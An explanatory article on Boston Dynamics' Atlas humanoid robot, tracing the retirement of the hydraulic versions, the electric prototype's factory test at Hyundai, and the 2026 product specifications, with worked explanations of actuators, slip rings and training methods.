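# Design and specifications of the production electric Atlas humanoid robot

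## The hydraulic Atlas and why it was retired, 2013 to 2024

Atlas is an industrial robot with two legs and two arms. Boston Dynamics, an American company owned by Hyundai Motor Group, unveiled the version intended for sale on 5 January 2026 at CES, a trade show in Las Vegas. Electric motors move this version, and Boston Dynamics says the robot's work ranges from handling materials to filling orders.

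From 2013 until April 2024, Boston Dynamics built several generations of hydraulic Atlas, all research robots that used oil to move their joints. Much of the later design makes sense only in light of the problems these robots had.

### How the two kinds of joint work

An actuator is the unit that drives a joint, as a muscle does in the body. A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a robot can move. A door hinge has one. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025), which maps robot joints onto human ones, counts three in the human neck and two in the ankle, since the foot tips up and down and also rolls inward and outward. According to Ficht and Behnke's *Bipedal Humanoid Hardware Design* (2021), a humanoid leg usually has six: three at the hip, one at the knee and two at the ankle. Each degree of freedom normally needs its own actuator, so adding one also adds weight, heat and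 another part that can break.

Torque is turning force, measured in newton-metres. It equals the force multiplied by its distance from the pivot. Holding a 5 kg bag at arm's length, about 0.6 m from the shoulder, takes roughly 5 × 9.8 × 0.6 ≈ 29 newton-metres at the shoulder, not counting the weight of the arm. Pulling the bag in to half that distance halves the torque.

A hydraulic joint works much like the arm of an excavator. A pump, which on Atlas was electric, sends oil under high pressure through hoses or internal channels to a valve for each joint. The valve lets oil into one side of a cylinder and out of the other, and the difference in pressure slides a piston, which pushes or pulls a lever to bend the joint. Sensors measure the joint's position and force, and a computer compares the readings with the intended movement and adjusts the valve to correct the error.

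The force on a hydraulic piston is the pressure difference across it multiplied by its area. At 15 megapascals, about 150 times atmospheric pressure, a piston 2.5 cm across pushes with about 7,500 newtons, enough to lift three-quarters of a tonne. One central pump can feed every joint, so the limbs need to carry only cylinders, plumbing and perhaps valves.

In an electric joint, current flows through coils, creating a magnetic field that turns a rotor. A motor small enough to fit inside a knee spins fast but produces little torque, so gears reduce its speed and increase its torque. An ideal 100-to-1 reducer multiplies torque by 100 and divides speed by 100. A position sensor, now usually magnetic, measures the joint's angle. The controller compares that angle with the target angle, adjusts the current, and repeats this while the robot is on.

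High-ratio gearing causes two problems for a robot that runs and jumps. It makes the joints rigid, so the shock of a landing goes straight into the gears, and it makes it harder for the controller to sense force by inferring torque from motor current. Ficht and Behnke describe two ways to address this. NASA's Valkyrie humanoid has springs in its actuators. MIT's four-legged Mini Cheetah has wide, flat motors with a gear ratio of only 6 to 1, so its joints yield enough to absorb impacts and its controller can infer torque from the current.

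Hydraulic actuators long produced more force than electric motors of the same size. Electric motors are limited by heat and by magnetic saturation, the point past which extra current yields little extra magnetic force. More power has therefore meant a larger motor, which a walking robot has to carry. Hydraulic cylinders scale up well, and Ficht and Behnke note that they can stop completely under a heavy load without damage, even in dirt and water that would ruin a motor.

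Hydraulic actuators also have an advantage in holding a position, because the oil trapped behind a closed valve supports the piston. An electric motor holding a weight must draw current the whole time, even though it does no useful work. The heat in its coils grows with the square of that current, so twice the torque produces about four times the heat. *Behind the scenes* (Oitzman, 2025) notes that hydraulic pressure used to stiffen the joints, whereas the electric joints must correct themselves constantly, and that a video of the later electric robot shows the spine reacting as the arms place heavy parts. Hydraulic holding still uses some energy, because the pump has to maintain the pressure and some oil seeps past the valves.

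Hydraulic actuation is less efficient than electric actuation. A central pump supplies oil at one pressure to joints that need very different amounts of force. When the pressure is set high enough for a jump but an elbow only has to push gently, a valve throttles the flow and the surplus energy turns into heat. An electric joint draws roughly the power its own task requires.

Hydraulic pumps are also loud. Flexible hoses limit how far a joint can turn, and they leak over time. Engineers can instead route the oil through channels inside the robot's structural parts, but they have to plan for this from the start. Electric motors need no hydraulic oil, but they are not easier to maintain in every respect, since an overload can destroy one.

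### Three generations of hydraulic robot

Boston Dynamics developed the first Atlas for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA was running the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest in which robots attempted tasks they might face in a disaster zone. It gave seven of the teams an identical Atlas each so that they could concentrate on software. The teams first saw the robot at the company's headquarters in Waltham, Massachusetts, on 8 July 2013. DARPA (2013) listed it at 6 feet 2 inches (1.88 m) and 330 pounds (150 kg), with 28 hydraulic joints. Ficht and Behnke later gave its weight as 152 kg, and *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019) gave it as 155 kg.

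This robot could not operate without a tether, which, according to DARPA's *Atlas Robot Debuts*, connected it to an off-board power supply and to the computer an operator used to command it. According to the 2019 paper, the tether also carried cooling water, which suggests that much of the incoming power became heat. The robot was so loud that everyone near it had to wear hearing protection.

DARPA banned all cords for the finals in June 2015, and Boston Dynamics rebuilt the robot, keeping only the lower legs and feet. The new version had a 3.7-kilowatt-hour lithium-ion battery that could power perhaps an hour of mixed walking, standing and tool use, according to DARPA's *Upgraded Atlas Robot to Go Wireless as the Stakes Are Raised* (2015). A one-hour runtime implies an average draw of 3.7 kilowatts, more than a domestic kettle uses.

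The rebuild also reduced wasted energy directly, with a new variable-pressure pump. An operator could run the robot at medium pressure most of the time and switch to full pressure in bursts when a task needed force. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, expected teams to have to balance force against battery life. The pump also made the robot far quieter. The lower arms switched to electric motors nine years before the rest of the robot did, a change that DARPA expected to improve strength, dexterity and force sensing.

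An extra wrist joint in each arm brought the total to 30 degrees of freedom. *Predictive Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robot Locomotion* (2020), a thesis with experiments on one of these robots, lists six in each leg, seven in each arm, three in the pelvis and one in the neck. That robot belonged to the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, whose team placed second in the finals. The robot's battery lasted over an hour during the contest.

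The rebuilt robot's weight is less certain. DARPA gave 345 pounds (156.5 kg) in January 2015 and called the increase modest. The thesis gives 150 kg, which looks like the older machine's weight. Ficht and Behnke give 182 kg, citing a 2019 book chapter by three Boston Dynamics people, including Robert Playter, who became chief executive that year. The 182 kg figure is probably the better one for the finished robot. In January the teams were about to receive their machines with a "battery emulator" in place of the real battery, so DARPA's number may describe an incomplete robot. Aaron Saunders, then the company's vice president of engineering, also gave a higher figure in a 2018 talk, describing the contest robot as about 2 m tall and nearly 200 kg (Heney, 2018, *Evolution of Boston Dynamics Atlas Robot*).

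Google had meanwhile bought Boston Dynamics in 2013, and the engineers took the opportunity to redesign the robot completely. The new version, first shown in February 2016, is the Atlas seen in the jumping and parkour videos. It carried its own battery and, like its predecessors, used electricity to pump oil. Ackerman (2016), in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted the company's description of the robot as about 5 feet 9 inches (1.75 m) tall and 180 pounds (82 kg).

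Two years later Saunders described a shorter robot, 1.5 m tall and 80 kg, with 28 degrees of freedom, that ran for 30 to 60 minutes depending on what it was doing. Ficht and Behnke agree on the height and on 28 actuators, but give its weight as 75 kg in one place and 80 kg in another. In March 2021 CBS News, in *Boston Dynamics*, gave nearly 5 feet and 175 pounds, or about 1.5 m and 79 kg, consistent with Saunders's figures. It is unclear whether the company shrank the robot again after February 2016 or published a wrong height at first. The robot now weighed less than half as much as it had at the 2015 finals and, by Saunders's account, kept its predecessor's strength and range of movement.

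Boston Dynamics found few high-performance servo valves on the market at the scale it needed, so it developed its own. The valve had separate modes for ordinary control, braking a limb and letting it coast, and it leaked very little oil when closed. Most of the power that a walking robot uses goes into swinging its legs and stopping them, so a lighter leg reduces the power needed for each step. The company 3D-printed the legs with the structure, oil channels and actuator cylinders in a single piece. This cut the inertia considerably, but the printed metal needed so many finishing steps that, according to Saunders, they reduced the benefit. The company even struggled to find a firm willing to hone a cylinder inside a printed part. The hydraulic power unit, in the middle of the body, turned electrical power into oil pressure and approached one kilowatt per kilogram.

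Heney reports that Saunders closed by asking an audience of hydraulics manufacturers to make more small components, because his company would rather do robotics than develop valves. The limited supply of these parts was an inconvenience for a research robot, but a product would have needed them in quantity, with spares.

### What the robots could do, and what kept them out of factories

In the 2016 video, the small Atlas walked outdoors, lifted boxes and got up by itself after a fall. Later it ran, did backflips and danced. When CBS visited in 2021, a technician set only the robot's speed and direction by remote control, while its software handled balance and used camera data to choose where to step. Marc Raibert, the founder, described its intelligence as mostly athletic and said it could not carry out a request to go and find him a soda.

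The hydraulic Atlas began handling objects late in the program. In one of its last big demonstrations, it moved a plank, picked up a bag of tools and carried it to a worker on a mock building site. *Boston Dynamics debuts electric version of Atlas humanoid robot* (Demaitre, 2024) reports that in its final months it handled car parts and other real products of up to 25 pounds (11.3 kg). Hydraulic power therefore did not prevent the robot from at least starting on the kind of work the product version is for.

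However, Saunders told his 2018 audience that the robot did not make money and that its purpose was to drive innovation inside the company. CBS reported that it cost tens of millions of dollars to develop and was not for sale. The robot's body also reflected this purpose. Laughing Squid's *Why Boston Dynamics Gave Their Atlas Robot a Head* quotes Taylor Frey-Baker, a mechanical engineer at the company, explaining that the acrobatic version had no head because it needed to see only the ground directly in front of it. Such a limited view would be a serious shortcoming in a robot working among people in a factory.

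The hydraulic Atlas also ran for only half an hour to an hour on a charge, which is too short for a work shift. "We break them all the time," Raibert told CBS, explaining that the company pushed its robots to failure on purpose. Bill Washburn, who repaired them, said that in the worst cases the bottom of the robot came off the top and "the hydraulic hoses are the only thing holding it together".

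The best-known evidence of the oil leaks is Boston Dynamics' own farewell video of April 2024, which mixes stunts with accidents. Several of the accidents show fluid gushing out, according to *Hydraulic humanoid retires and electric successor is revealed* in the trade magazine Drives & Controls. A press account excerpted by the news site OODA Loop says that a foot appears to snap off and oil floods the floor, and that at other times the robot springs a leak, sprays a fine mist and goes limp. It also describes thick black hoses looping round the shoulders and hips. Scott Kuindersma, who directs robotics research at the company, later said that the old laboratory had "a thin coat of oil on it at all times", Oitzman reported in March 2025.

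Boston Dynamics picked the clips in the video when it was about to introduce a replacement, so they may not be representative. Most of the accidents followed stunts that no factory would ask for, and some failures had nothing to do with hydraulics. The BBC's *Bye, robot* mentions Atlas walking into a lift door, falling down stairs and struggling to put a box on a shelf. The contest robots, which were used less strenuously, could go for months without maintenance, according to Ficht and Behnke. But when one needed a repair or an upgrade, only the manufacturer could do it, and the team's work stopped in the meantime. That dependence may matter more to a factory than leaks, because a production line can tolerate wiping up fluid more easily than waiting for Boston Dynamics to fix a robot.

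A robot that leaks hydraulic fluid is still a problem around car parts and people on foot, and Kuindersma's remark suggests that leaks were routine rather than confined to spectacular crashes. Boston Dynamics cites reduced complexity, quieter operation and better energy efficiency as its reasons for going electric, but does not quantify any of them. Demaitre adds that the old robot had a limited range of motion, a natural consequence of running hoses across joints.

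These drawbacks all predated 2024. The company had known about the noise since 2013 and had been trying to reduce the waste since at least 2015, but it kept hydraulics because it needed the force they provided. In 2016 Ackerman inferred that electric motors could not yet move a 180-pound walking robot, and he considered the messier hydraulic system a reasonable compromise. The company was able to switch in 2024 because electric motors had improved.

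In IEEE Spectrum's *Boston Dynamics’ Robert Playter on the New Atlas*, an interview from April 2024, Playter recalled that Boston Dynamics had faced the same choice between hydraulics and electric motors with Spot, its four-legged inspection robot, and found that it could build light, powerful electric motors. He first said that these had the same responsiveness and strength as hydraulics, then corrected himself to "sufficient". He also said that the company had compared the two humanoids and found the electric Atlas stronger than the hydraulic one, but he gave no torque figures. If he was right, the main reason to put up with the leaks, noise and home-made valves of hydraulics was gone.

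Boston Dynamics passed from Google to SoftBank in 2017, and Hyundai then agreed to buy a majority stake for more than a billion dollars. The Hyundai deal also brought pressure to turn research into revenue. By April 2024 Spot had over 1,500 deployments, and Boston Dynamics argued that customers who had done well with Spot and with Stretch, its box-moving warehouse robot, were eager for a humanoid.

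Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas on 16 April 2024. The text under its farewell video read, "It's time for our hydraulic Atlas robot to kick back and relax." Thubron quoted this line in *Farewell, Atlas* and wondered whether a successor was on its way. Boston Dynamics showed the electric Atlas the next day.

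## The electric prototype and its factory test, 2024 to 2025

The electric Atlas that replaced the hydraulic robot in April 2024 was a prototype. Boston Dynamics took this design to a Hyundai factory in October 2025 and still used it on stage at CES in January 2026, when the company unveiled the product version. In a CES interview posted on Dailymotion, a company representative called the robot on stage "our research version" and distinguished it from the one meant for mass production.

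In the debut video, the robot folds over itself to stand up from the floor and then steps toward the camera, according to IoT World Today's *Boston Dynamics Unveils Electric Version of Atlas Humanoid Robot*. CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot* reports that it can get up using only its feet. No person could copy the movement, because human hips do not bend far enough in the required directions. Playter told IEEE Spectrum that the engineers had not really thought about getting up this way until they noticed that the joints allowed it.

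Electric motors drove all the joints. *Boston Dynamics robot goes electric and gets huge upgrades* reports that the robot was slimmer than its predecessor and quotes Playter as saying that the company had built custom actuators for most joints. Playter told IEEE Spectrum that most of the joints were stronger than those of an elite athlete, but he gave no torque figures. At that point Boston Dynamics had built only its first electric Atlas. Playter told Demaitre that designing a new robot from scratch takes "a solid year".

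Boston Dynamics called the video "the first look at a real product", but it expected to spend the next few years testing uses for the robot with a few customers, beginning with Hyundai. Aaron Yabroff, the company's head of industrial design, later said in a Boston Dynamics webinar that the prototype was designed purely for performance and that even its outer panels served a function.

### Why a joint that never stops turning saves steps

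CBS reported that the prototype can turn its arms, head and torso through 360 degrees. Futurism's *Joint Break*, which describes the CES demonstration, lists the hips, wrists and neck as joints capable of what the company calls "continuous rotation".

A joint with continuous rotation has no mechanical stops, so it can always turn the shorter way to its target, which is at most half a turn, and it never has to unwind. A joint with stops cannot always do this, even if its range is 360 degrees. For example, if a waist joint has stops 170 degrees to either side, a robot facing 160 degrees to the left must swing back through 320 degrees to face 160 degrees to the right, although the two directions are only 40 degrees apart. Without stops, it could turn the 40 degrees directly.

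Atlas can turn at the waist without moving its feet, which is useful in a work cell, a small area of a factory laid out for one task. A typical cell might have a rack of parts on one side and a cart on the other. A robot carrying a part between them could turn with several small steps, as a person does, but at each step it would have to shift its weight onto one foot, swing the other and correct for the load in its hands. CBS correspondent Bill Whitaker watched Atlas reverse direction by rotating its upper body 180 degrees.

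The robot can also turn while it walks, so the turn adds no extra time. In a video from October 2024, it walked backward with its hips turned 180 degrees while its torso rotated to face the next job (Oitzman, 2024, *Atlas humanoid robot shows increasing competence in latest Boston Dynamics video*).

Playter expected these joints to make the robot "very efficient" but gave no measurement of the time saved. If, for example, turning at the waist were two seconds faster than stepping round, a job with two turns per part would save four seconds per part, or about 33 minutes over 500 parts. The saving would probably be smaller with heavy parts, because swinging a load at arm's length twists the feet against the floor, so the robot would have to turn more slowly to keep its footing.

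A joint that turned 180 degrees each way and then stopped would provide most of this benefit. The team went further partly because it made manufacturing more convenient. Frey-Baker, the mechanical engineer who works on the robot's head, says in an interview published by Boston Dynamics that Atlas uses the same actuators in many places, and that the team reused one in the neck instead of adding a stop or designing a new actuator. She adds that the turning head makes it easy to tell where the robot is looking.

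### How power and data cross a turning joint

Robots usually carry power and data to the motors, sensors and computers in their limbs through wires that run past the joints. Kuindersma told CBS that wires breaking over time is a common reliability problem in robots, and that in Atlas "we don't have any wires that go across those rotating parts anymore".

Repeated flexing breaks wires through metal fatigue. Bending a wire stretches the copper on the outside of the curve and squeezes it on the inside. In a round strand, the greatest stretch is roughly the strand's diameter divided by twice the radius of the bend. A solid wire 1 mm thick, bent to a radius of 20 mm, stretches by 1/40, or 2.5%, which deforms the copper permanently. A strand 0.1 mm thick stretches by only 0.25% in the same bend, so cables for moving machinery contain many fine strands. Repeated bending can still start small cracks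 in them. As strands break, the remaining ones carry more current. The cable may then work at some joint angles and cut out at others, which makes the fault hard to find.

A joint that swings back and forth every five seconds, day and night, flexes its cable more than six million times a year. An ordinary cable will not work if the joint can also keep turning in one direction, because each full turn adds another twist until the wires snap, as American Slip Rings' *What is a Slip Ring?* explains.

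A joint with a limited range of rotation can use a coiled cable that winds and unwinds like a clock spring. *Independent pan of coaxial robotic arm and perception housing*, a patent document for a different robot, describes such a joint, with a hard stop that limits rotation to the range the coil allows. Honeybee Robotics' *Power & Signal Transfer* recommends a similar device, the twist capsule, as a potentially cheaper choice for limited rotation, and states that continuous rotation requires a slip ring.

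A slip ring is a conducting ring on one side of the joint, with a contact on the other side pressing against it. As the joint turns, the contact slides round the ring and current keeps flowing. Several rings side by side can carry separate circuits. According to Motion Control Tips, modern slip rings carry power, sensor signals and even Ethernet, and Kinova's Jaco2 robot arm has them in its joints so that the joints can rotate without limit. Slip rings avoid the problem of bending wires, but their contacts gradually wear from rubbing.

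Other methods avoid contact, so they don't wear out through rubbing. A fibre-optic rotary joint sends data across the gap as light, usually infrared. Analog Devices' *60 GHz Wireless Data Interconnect for Slip Ring Applications* covers this method and short-range radio. Both methods carry data, but powering a motor still requires a slip ring or a pair of coils that pass energy across the gap, as in a wireless phone charger.

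Boston Dynamics has not disclosed which method Atlas uses. Its patents suggest that Atlas most likely uses slip rings, at least for power. *Electrical Transfer Assemblies for Robotic Devices* (2024) describes a slip ring flat enough to fit inside a joint's actuator. Two circuit boards face each other across a narrow gap, and one turns relative to the other. One board has concentric rings, which may be coated in hard gold, and the other has small leaf springs that press on the rings. Wide rings can carry power, and narrow rings can carry data.

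Much of the design concerns how hard each spring should press. A spring may bounce and lose contact if it presses too lightly, and friction wears it out if it presses too hard. The document suggests about 0.1 newtons per spring, which is roughly the weight of 10 grams and about a tenth of the force in some existing designs. The design also spreads the current over many springs.

The resistance of an electrical contact falls roughly with the square root of the force pressing it down. If ten springs replace one and each presses a tenth as hard, each new contact has √10, or about 3.2, times the original resistance. But current can flow through all ten at once, so their combined resistance is a tenth of that, or about 32% of the original. The total force stays the same and so, in simple terms, does the friction. Each spring also wears more slowly because it presses more gently.

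For durability, the slip ring's springs can have palladium-alloy tips, and a fluorine-based lubricant avoids the breakdown that tiny electric arcs cause in ordinary oils. Plastic bumpers keep a shock from crushing the springs. Each spring has a wide tab that a machine can pick up and solder, whereas workers typically load the springs of existing slip rings by hand. This difference would affect costs for a company planning to put a slip ring in many joints of thousands of robots.

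The document lists a spring life of more than ten million cycles, where a cycle appears to be a full revolution. A joint that turns half a revolution out and half a revolution back every five seconds would reach ten million cycles in about 19 months of non-stop work. Most joints move less than that, so the contacts could last considerably longer, but they would still wear.

Patent Leaderboard's *Steven D. Potter* lists this patent under Boston Dynamics, with a grant date of April 2025. The timing also fits the electric robot's development. The US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after their first filing, so this one was probably first filed around the end of 2022, when the robot was probably in development. However, the document never mentions Atlas. Its drawings include both four-legged and two-legged robots, and wheel drives are another proposed use for the device.

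The company has also worked on moving data without contact. In December 2022, it filed for the patent *Data transfer assemblies for robotic devices* (2025), which covers routing data between a robot's processors and its other electronics. A follow-up application claims a robot with a transmitter and receiver at each of two joints, which send data by electromagnetic waves at 100 megabits per second or more. The patent examiner rejected all of its claims as obvious in February 2026, and the application was still pending in late May, according to Prosecution Insights' *Data Transfer Assemblies for Robotic Devices* (2026). The rejection has no bearing on whether the design works. Atlas could use slip rings for power and wireless links for data, or slip rings for both.

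### Part sequencing and how the robot learned it

Boston Dynamics had chosen the robot's first job by April 2024, when Playter told Demaitre that the target was "a lot of parts movement" in car production and that factory tests would start the following year. The company had learned from Spot, which he described as a technology for which it had to find a product. He also thought that hardly any single repetitive task would justify a machine as complex as a humanoid, so Atlas would need to do a set of related tasks.

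Part sequencing is one such family of tasks. A car factory builds different versions of a model one after another on the same line, so the next three cars might each need a different trim part. Someone has to take parts out of the suppliers' containers and put them on a cart in the order the cars will arrive. Because the parts vary in shape and weight and do not always sit in exactly the same place, the job is awkward for a conventional robot arm that repeats a fixed movement. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) still lists part sequencing first among the tasks for the product version.

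The October 2024 video showed the prototype pulling large car parts off shelves and carrying them to another fixture. According to Oitzman, Boston Dynamics said that nobody was operating the robot remotely and that none of its movements were preprogrammed. The robot worked out its movements as it went, using 3D vision, force sensors and measurements of its own joint positions. It could detect when a fixture had moved, and it could react if it tripped, hit something or failed to insert a part.

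Atlas's reaction to a failed insertion is the most useful evidence in the video, because small misalignments are bound to happen in a factory. But the video was the company's own demonstration, and Oitzman's report contains no success rate or working speed. Playter had acknowledged six months earlier that nobody had yet proved a humanoid could handle any one of a thousand different parts.

Boston Dynamics taught the robot partly by demonstration. In one session that CBS filmed, Kevin Bergamin, a machine learning scientist at the company, wore a virtual-reality headset and directly controlled the robot's arms and hands from a distance, which is called teleoperation. He guided the robot through stacking cups and tying a knot, repeating each task until the robot succeeded.

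Each successful attempt produces a recording of what the robot sensed and what the operator made it do at each moment. Engineers use these recordings to train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, to produce the operator's movements from the sensor readings. Once the network does this well enough, the robot can try the task without the operator. "It's more about teaching, and demonstrations, and machine learning than manual programming," Kuindersma said, as quoted by The American Bazaar.

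This method depends on how well a person can do the job through the equipment. Kuindersma told CBS that operators still have difficulty precisely controlling the force of the robot's three-digit hands, and that better teleoperation systems would allow more delicate work. Playter told Demaitre that teleoperation was just a way to supply examples. He wanted people eventually to give the robot broader instructions, without telling it where to grasp an object.

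The company also used simulation to train whole-body movement, so the early falls did not involve a physical robot. Whitaker did jumping jacks in a motion-capture suit, which recorded his movements. The robot could not copy his joint angles because its body has different proportions. To find a version of the movement that worked for the robot, more than 4,000 simulated copies of Atlas practised for six hours, on slippery floors and slopes and with stiff joints. If each copy ran at normal speed, that would be more than 24,000 hours of practice, or nearly three years for one robot working nonstop.

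In reinforcement learning, a program tries many variations, receives a score for each and gradually favours those that score well. In February 2025, Boston Dynamics (2025) announced a partnership with the Robotics & AI Institute to build a shared reinforcement learning system for the electric Atlas, aiming to combine movement and object handling.

In August 2025, Toyota Research Institute (2025) and Boston Dynamics showed a single neural network controlling the prototype's whole body. Gill Pratt, who had run the DARPA contest ten years earlier, heads the institute. Earlier humanoids that could handle objects while moving typically had one system for walking and balance and another for the arms. This network directed both the hands and the feet as the robot walked, crouched and lifted things in a long series of packing and sorting tasks. Researchers interfered by closing the lid of a box and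 sliding the box across the floor, and the robot adjusted.

The network learned new skills from human demonstrations, without new code for each skill. This matters for sequencing because a factory regularly introduces new parts, and reprogramming the robot by hand for each one would be slow. However, the August demonstration was not in a factory, and the announcement does not give the number of human demonstrations each skill needed or the robot's failure rate.

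### The roof-rack test of October 2025

Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported in May that Boston Dynamics planned to run Atlas's first commercial proof of concept at the Metaplant, Hyundai's new car plant near Savannah, Georgia. The plant has nearly 1,500 workers and more than 1,000 industrial robots, according to The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026).

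A crew from CBS's *60 Minutes* filmed Atlas there in October 2025, and the network broadcast the report on 4 January 2026. eWeek's *Meet 'Atlas'* (2026) and Weindl's *Atlas sorts car parts* both note that the robot was in a parts warehouse, practising sorting roof racks for the assembly line. The warehouse was a realistic place to test Atlas because sequencing happens there. It was also easier than working on the line, where a delay can hold up other people.

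Roof racks are a sensible choice for a first test because, although they are long and awkward to carry, they keep their shape when the robot picks them up, unlike a wiring harness or a rubber seal. Zack Jackowski, who runs the Atlas program, told Whitaker that the test was the first time Atlas had done real work outside the laboratory.

The robot worked autonomously, with nobody steering it during the task. The Robot Report describes the sorting as done "without human help", while Weindl writes that it was "largely without human assistance". Neither explains whether engineers set out the racks, restarted the robot after errors or stepped in at other times. A robot can also work autonomously after extensive human preparation, and Weindl reports that the team had trained this one specifically for work in a real production environment.

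CBS gave the robot's height and weight, but the published accounts of the broadcast include no measure of its work, such as how many racks it sorted per hour, how heavy they were, how many it dropped or misplaced, or how long it ran. A robot's usefulness for sequencing depends on these measures. If it handled 500 racks in a shift with 99% accuracy, a person would still have to correct five mistakes, and any they missed would put the wrong rack beside a car. If it took three times as long as a worker, it might not be worth using even with perfect accuracy.

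The broadcast showed Atlas falling over while attempting a duck walk, a low, crouching walk. The Robot Report describes the attempt alongside the training exercises rather than the factory work. Kuindersma said the team loves such moments because they often reveal something new about the system. That attitude is reasonable for a research robot, but a 200-pound machine falling near people is a hazard, and The Robot Report noted that the fall raised safety concerns about humanoids.

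CBS's figures of 5 feet 9 inches (1.75 m) and 200 pounds (about 91 kg) describe the prototype, not the product version, which Boston Dynamics lists at 1.9 m, about 15 cm taller. The two sets of figures are easy to confuse because CBS aired its report the night before the company unveiled the product version, and several news sites published the prototype's measurements on the day of the launch. Boston Dynamics also gave 5 feet 9 inches as the height of its hydraulic robot in 2016.

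In its launch announcement, Boston Dynamics called Hyundai its first customer, "with a completed deployment last year", presumably meaning the work in Georgia. "Proof of concept", the term from May, fits the known facts better, because "deployment" suggests a robot doing a regular job. CBS titled its story *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory*, and Weindl described Atlas as a research project not yet ready for industrial use. Heung-soo Kim, Hyundai's head of global strategy, called the development "very successful" so far and on track. Playter told CBS that it could still be several years before Atlas worked full-time at Hyundai.

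## The product version shown in January 2026 and its specification sheet

Boston Dynamics unveiled the product version at a Hyundai press event in a Las Vegas hotel ballroom on 5 January 2026, the day before the CES show floor opened. The robot that walked across the stage, however, was the older electric prototype.

### What the audience saw

The prototype got up from the floor and walked around for several minutes, sometimes waving to the crowd and swivelling its head like an owl, according to WBUR's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026). A nearby engineer piloted it remotely. Jackowski told the audience that in real use Atlas would move on its own.

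Boston Dynamics had never demonstrated Atlas live in public before. Robot makers usually prefer video because they can cut the failures. WBUR noted that a Russian humanoid had fallen on its face in front of an audience two months earlier. The Atlas demonstration appeared flawless. It was good evidence that the prototype's hardware and balance were reliable enough for a live show, but not that the robot could act autonomously, because a person was choosing its movements.

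At the end, the prototype swung its arms towards the product version, which was blue and looked slightly different. Crowe (2026) writes in *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid* that the product version had been behind a curtain. WBUR calls it a "static model", so it did not move on stage.

The product version probably did not move during the rest of the show either. Hyundai's booth displayed both versions, and Crowe reports that Boston Dynamics ran autonomous and teleoperated demonstrations there all week. In the autonomous one, described by The Investor (2026), Atlas placed car roof mouldings one at a time in the slots of a tiered rack. Engineers had trained it for the task over several days. They stood nearby wearing teleoperation equipment, ready to take over if the robot made a mistake, and their corrections became further training data. Aya Durbin, Boston Dynamics'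 head of humanoid application strategy, called it "a live experiment". The Investor does not report how often the engineers took over.

That article's text refers to the "next-generation Electric Atlas", which could mean either robot, but the photo caption identifies it as the prototype. Hyundai Motor Group's (2026) own account of the booth also describes the prototype sorting parts, and only lists the product version's features. A separate Hyundai Motor Group (2026) press release says the "Atlas prototype" demonstrated industrial work.

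Visitors therefore could not check the product version's figures against a working robot. Those figures come from the specification sheet, Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2025), a two-page sales document dated 23 December 2025. Boston Dynamics (2026) announced the launch 13 days later and said that production would begin immediately at its Boston headquarters. The company evidently settled the figures before it had built many of the robots, and it does not say which it measured and which were design targets.

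### Height, weight and joints

Boston Dynamics lists the height as 1.9 m, or 6.2 ft in decimal feet. In feet and inches, 1.9 m is about 6 ft 3 in.

Crowe's article converts the height of 6.2 ft to 1.8 m instead of 1.9 m. It also gives the reach as 2.2 m instead of 2.3 m, and the maximum load as 49.8 kg instead of 50 kg. Converting the rounded imperial figures back to metric gives 1.890 m, 2.286 m and 49.895 kg, so the errors probably came from cutting off the extra digits instead of rounding. The height error is the most misleading because it puts the product version only 5 cm above the prototype's 1.75 m, when the real difference is about 15 cm.

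The listed weight is 90 kg (198 lb), almost the same as the prototype's 200 pounds. Enlarging a robot equally in every direction increases its weight with the cube of its height, so a 1.9 m version of the 1.75 m prototype would weigh (1.9 ÷ 1.75)³, or about 1.28, times as much, roughly 116 kg. The product version is about 26 kg lighter than that, so its proportions, materials or parts must differ considerably from the prototype's. The comparison is rough because CBS gave a rounded weight for the prototype, and Boston Dynamics does not specify whether the 90 kg includes the battery.

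The product version has 56 degrees of freedom, twice as many as the last hydraulic Atlas. An object in space has six, because it can move along three directions and turn about three axes. An arm therefore needs at least six joints to put its hand at any position and angle within reach. With a seventh, the robot can swing its elbow out of the way while its hand stays still, which is useful when it reaches between the shelves of a rack. Further joints in the arm add less, but each extra joint in the hand gives the robot another way to shape its grip.

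Boston Dynamics has not published how the 56 degrees of freedom are divided among the robot's parts, but Humanoid.Guide, a robot directory, includes the hands in the total. As a rough estimate, if the robot has six joints in each leg and seven in each arm, like the hydraulic contest robot, plus three at the waist and two in the neck, that makes 31 and leaves 25 for the hands. At least one of these assumptions is probably wrong, since 25 does not divide evenly between two identical hands, but the hands likely account for a large part of the increase over the hydraulic robot.

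The number of degrees of freedom also differs from some published counts of actuators. Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants* reports that each Atlas will have about 10 actuators. It also reports that a planned American factory will make 350,000 actuators a year and that Hyundai plans to build 30,000 robots a year, or just under 12 actuators per robot. Two ordinary legs alone would use all 12. The reported count may include only the larger actuators, or only those from that factory.

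The sheet does not mention continuous rotation, but Boston Dynamics' product page, *Atlas*, lists the range of motion as "Continuous", and the launch announcement refers to "fully rotational joints". Neither specifies which joints rotate continuously. They cannot be all 56, because a finger that rotated continuously would be useless for gripping. On the prototype, they included the hips, wrists and neck.

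### Reach and lifting capacity

Boston Dynamics lists a reach of 2.3 m (7.5 ft) but does not say how it measured this. The figure could be how high above the floor the hand can reach, or the distance between the fingertips with both arms stretched out sideways. It cannot be the length of one arm, because the arm would then be longer than the robot is tall.

The 2.3 m figure seems more likely to be the overhead reach than the span of both arms, because Boston Dynamics gives it together with the height when it argues that Atlas can work where people do. An overhead reach of 2.3 m would put the hand only 40 cm above the top of the head, whereas a person of the same height can usually touch something at about 2.4 m or more. If the figure is the arm span, the arms are long for the body, since a person's span is usually close to their height. A factory operator with shelves at 2.2 m would still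 need to confirm which measurement it is and whether the robot can lift anything at that height.

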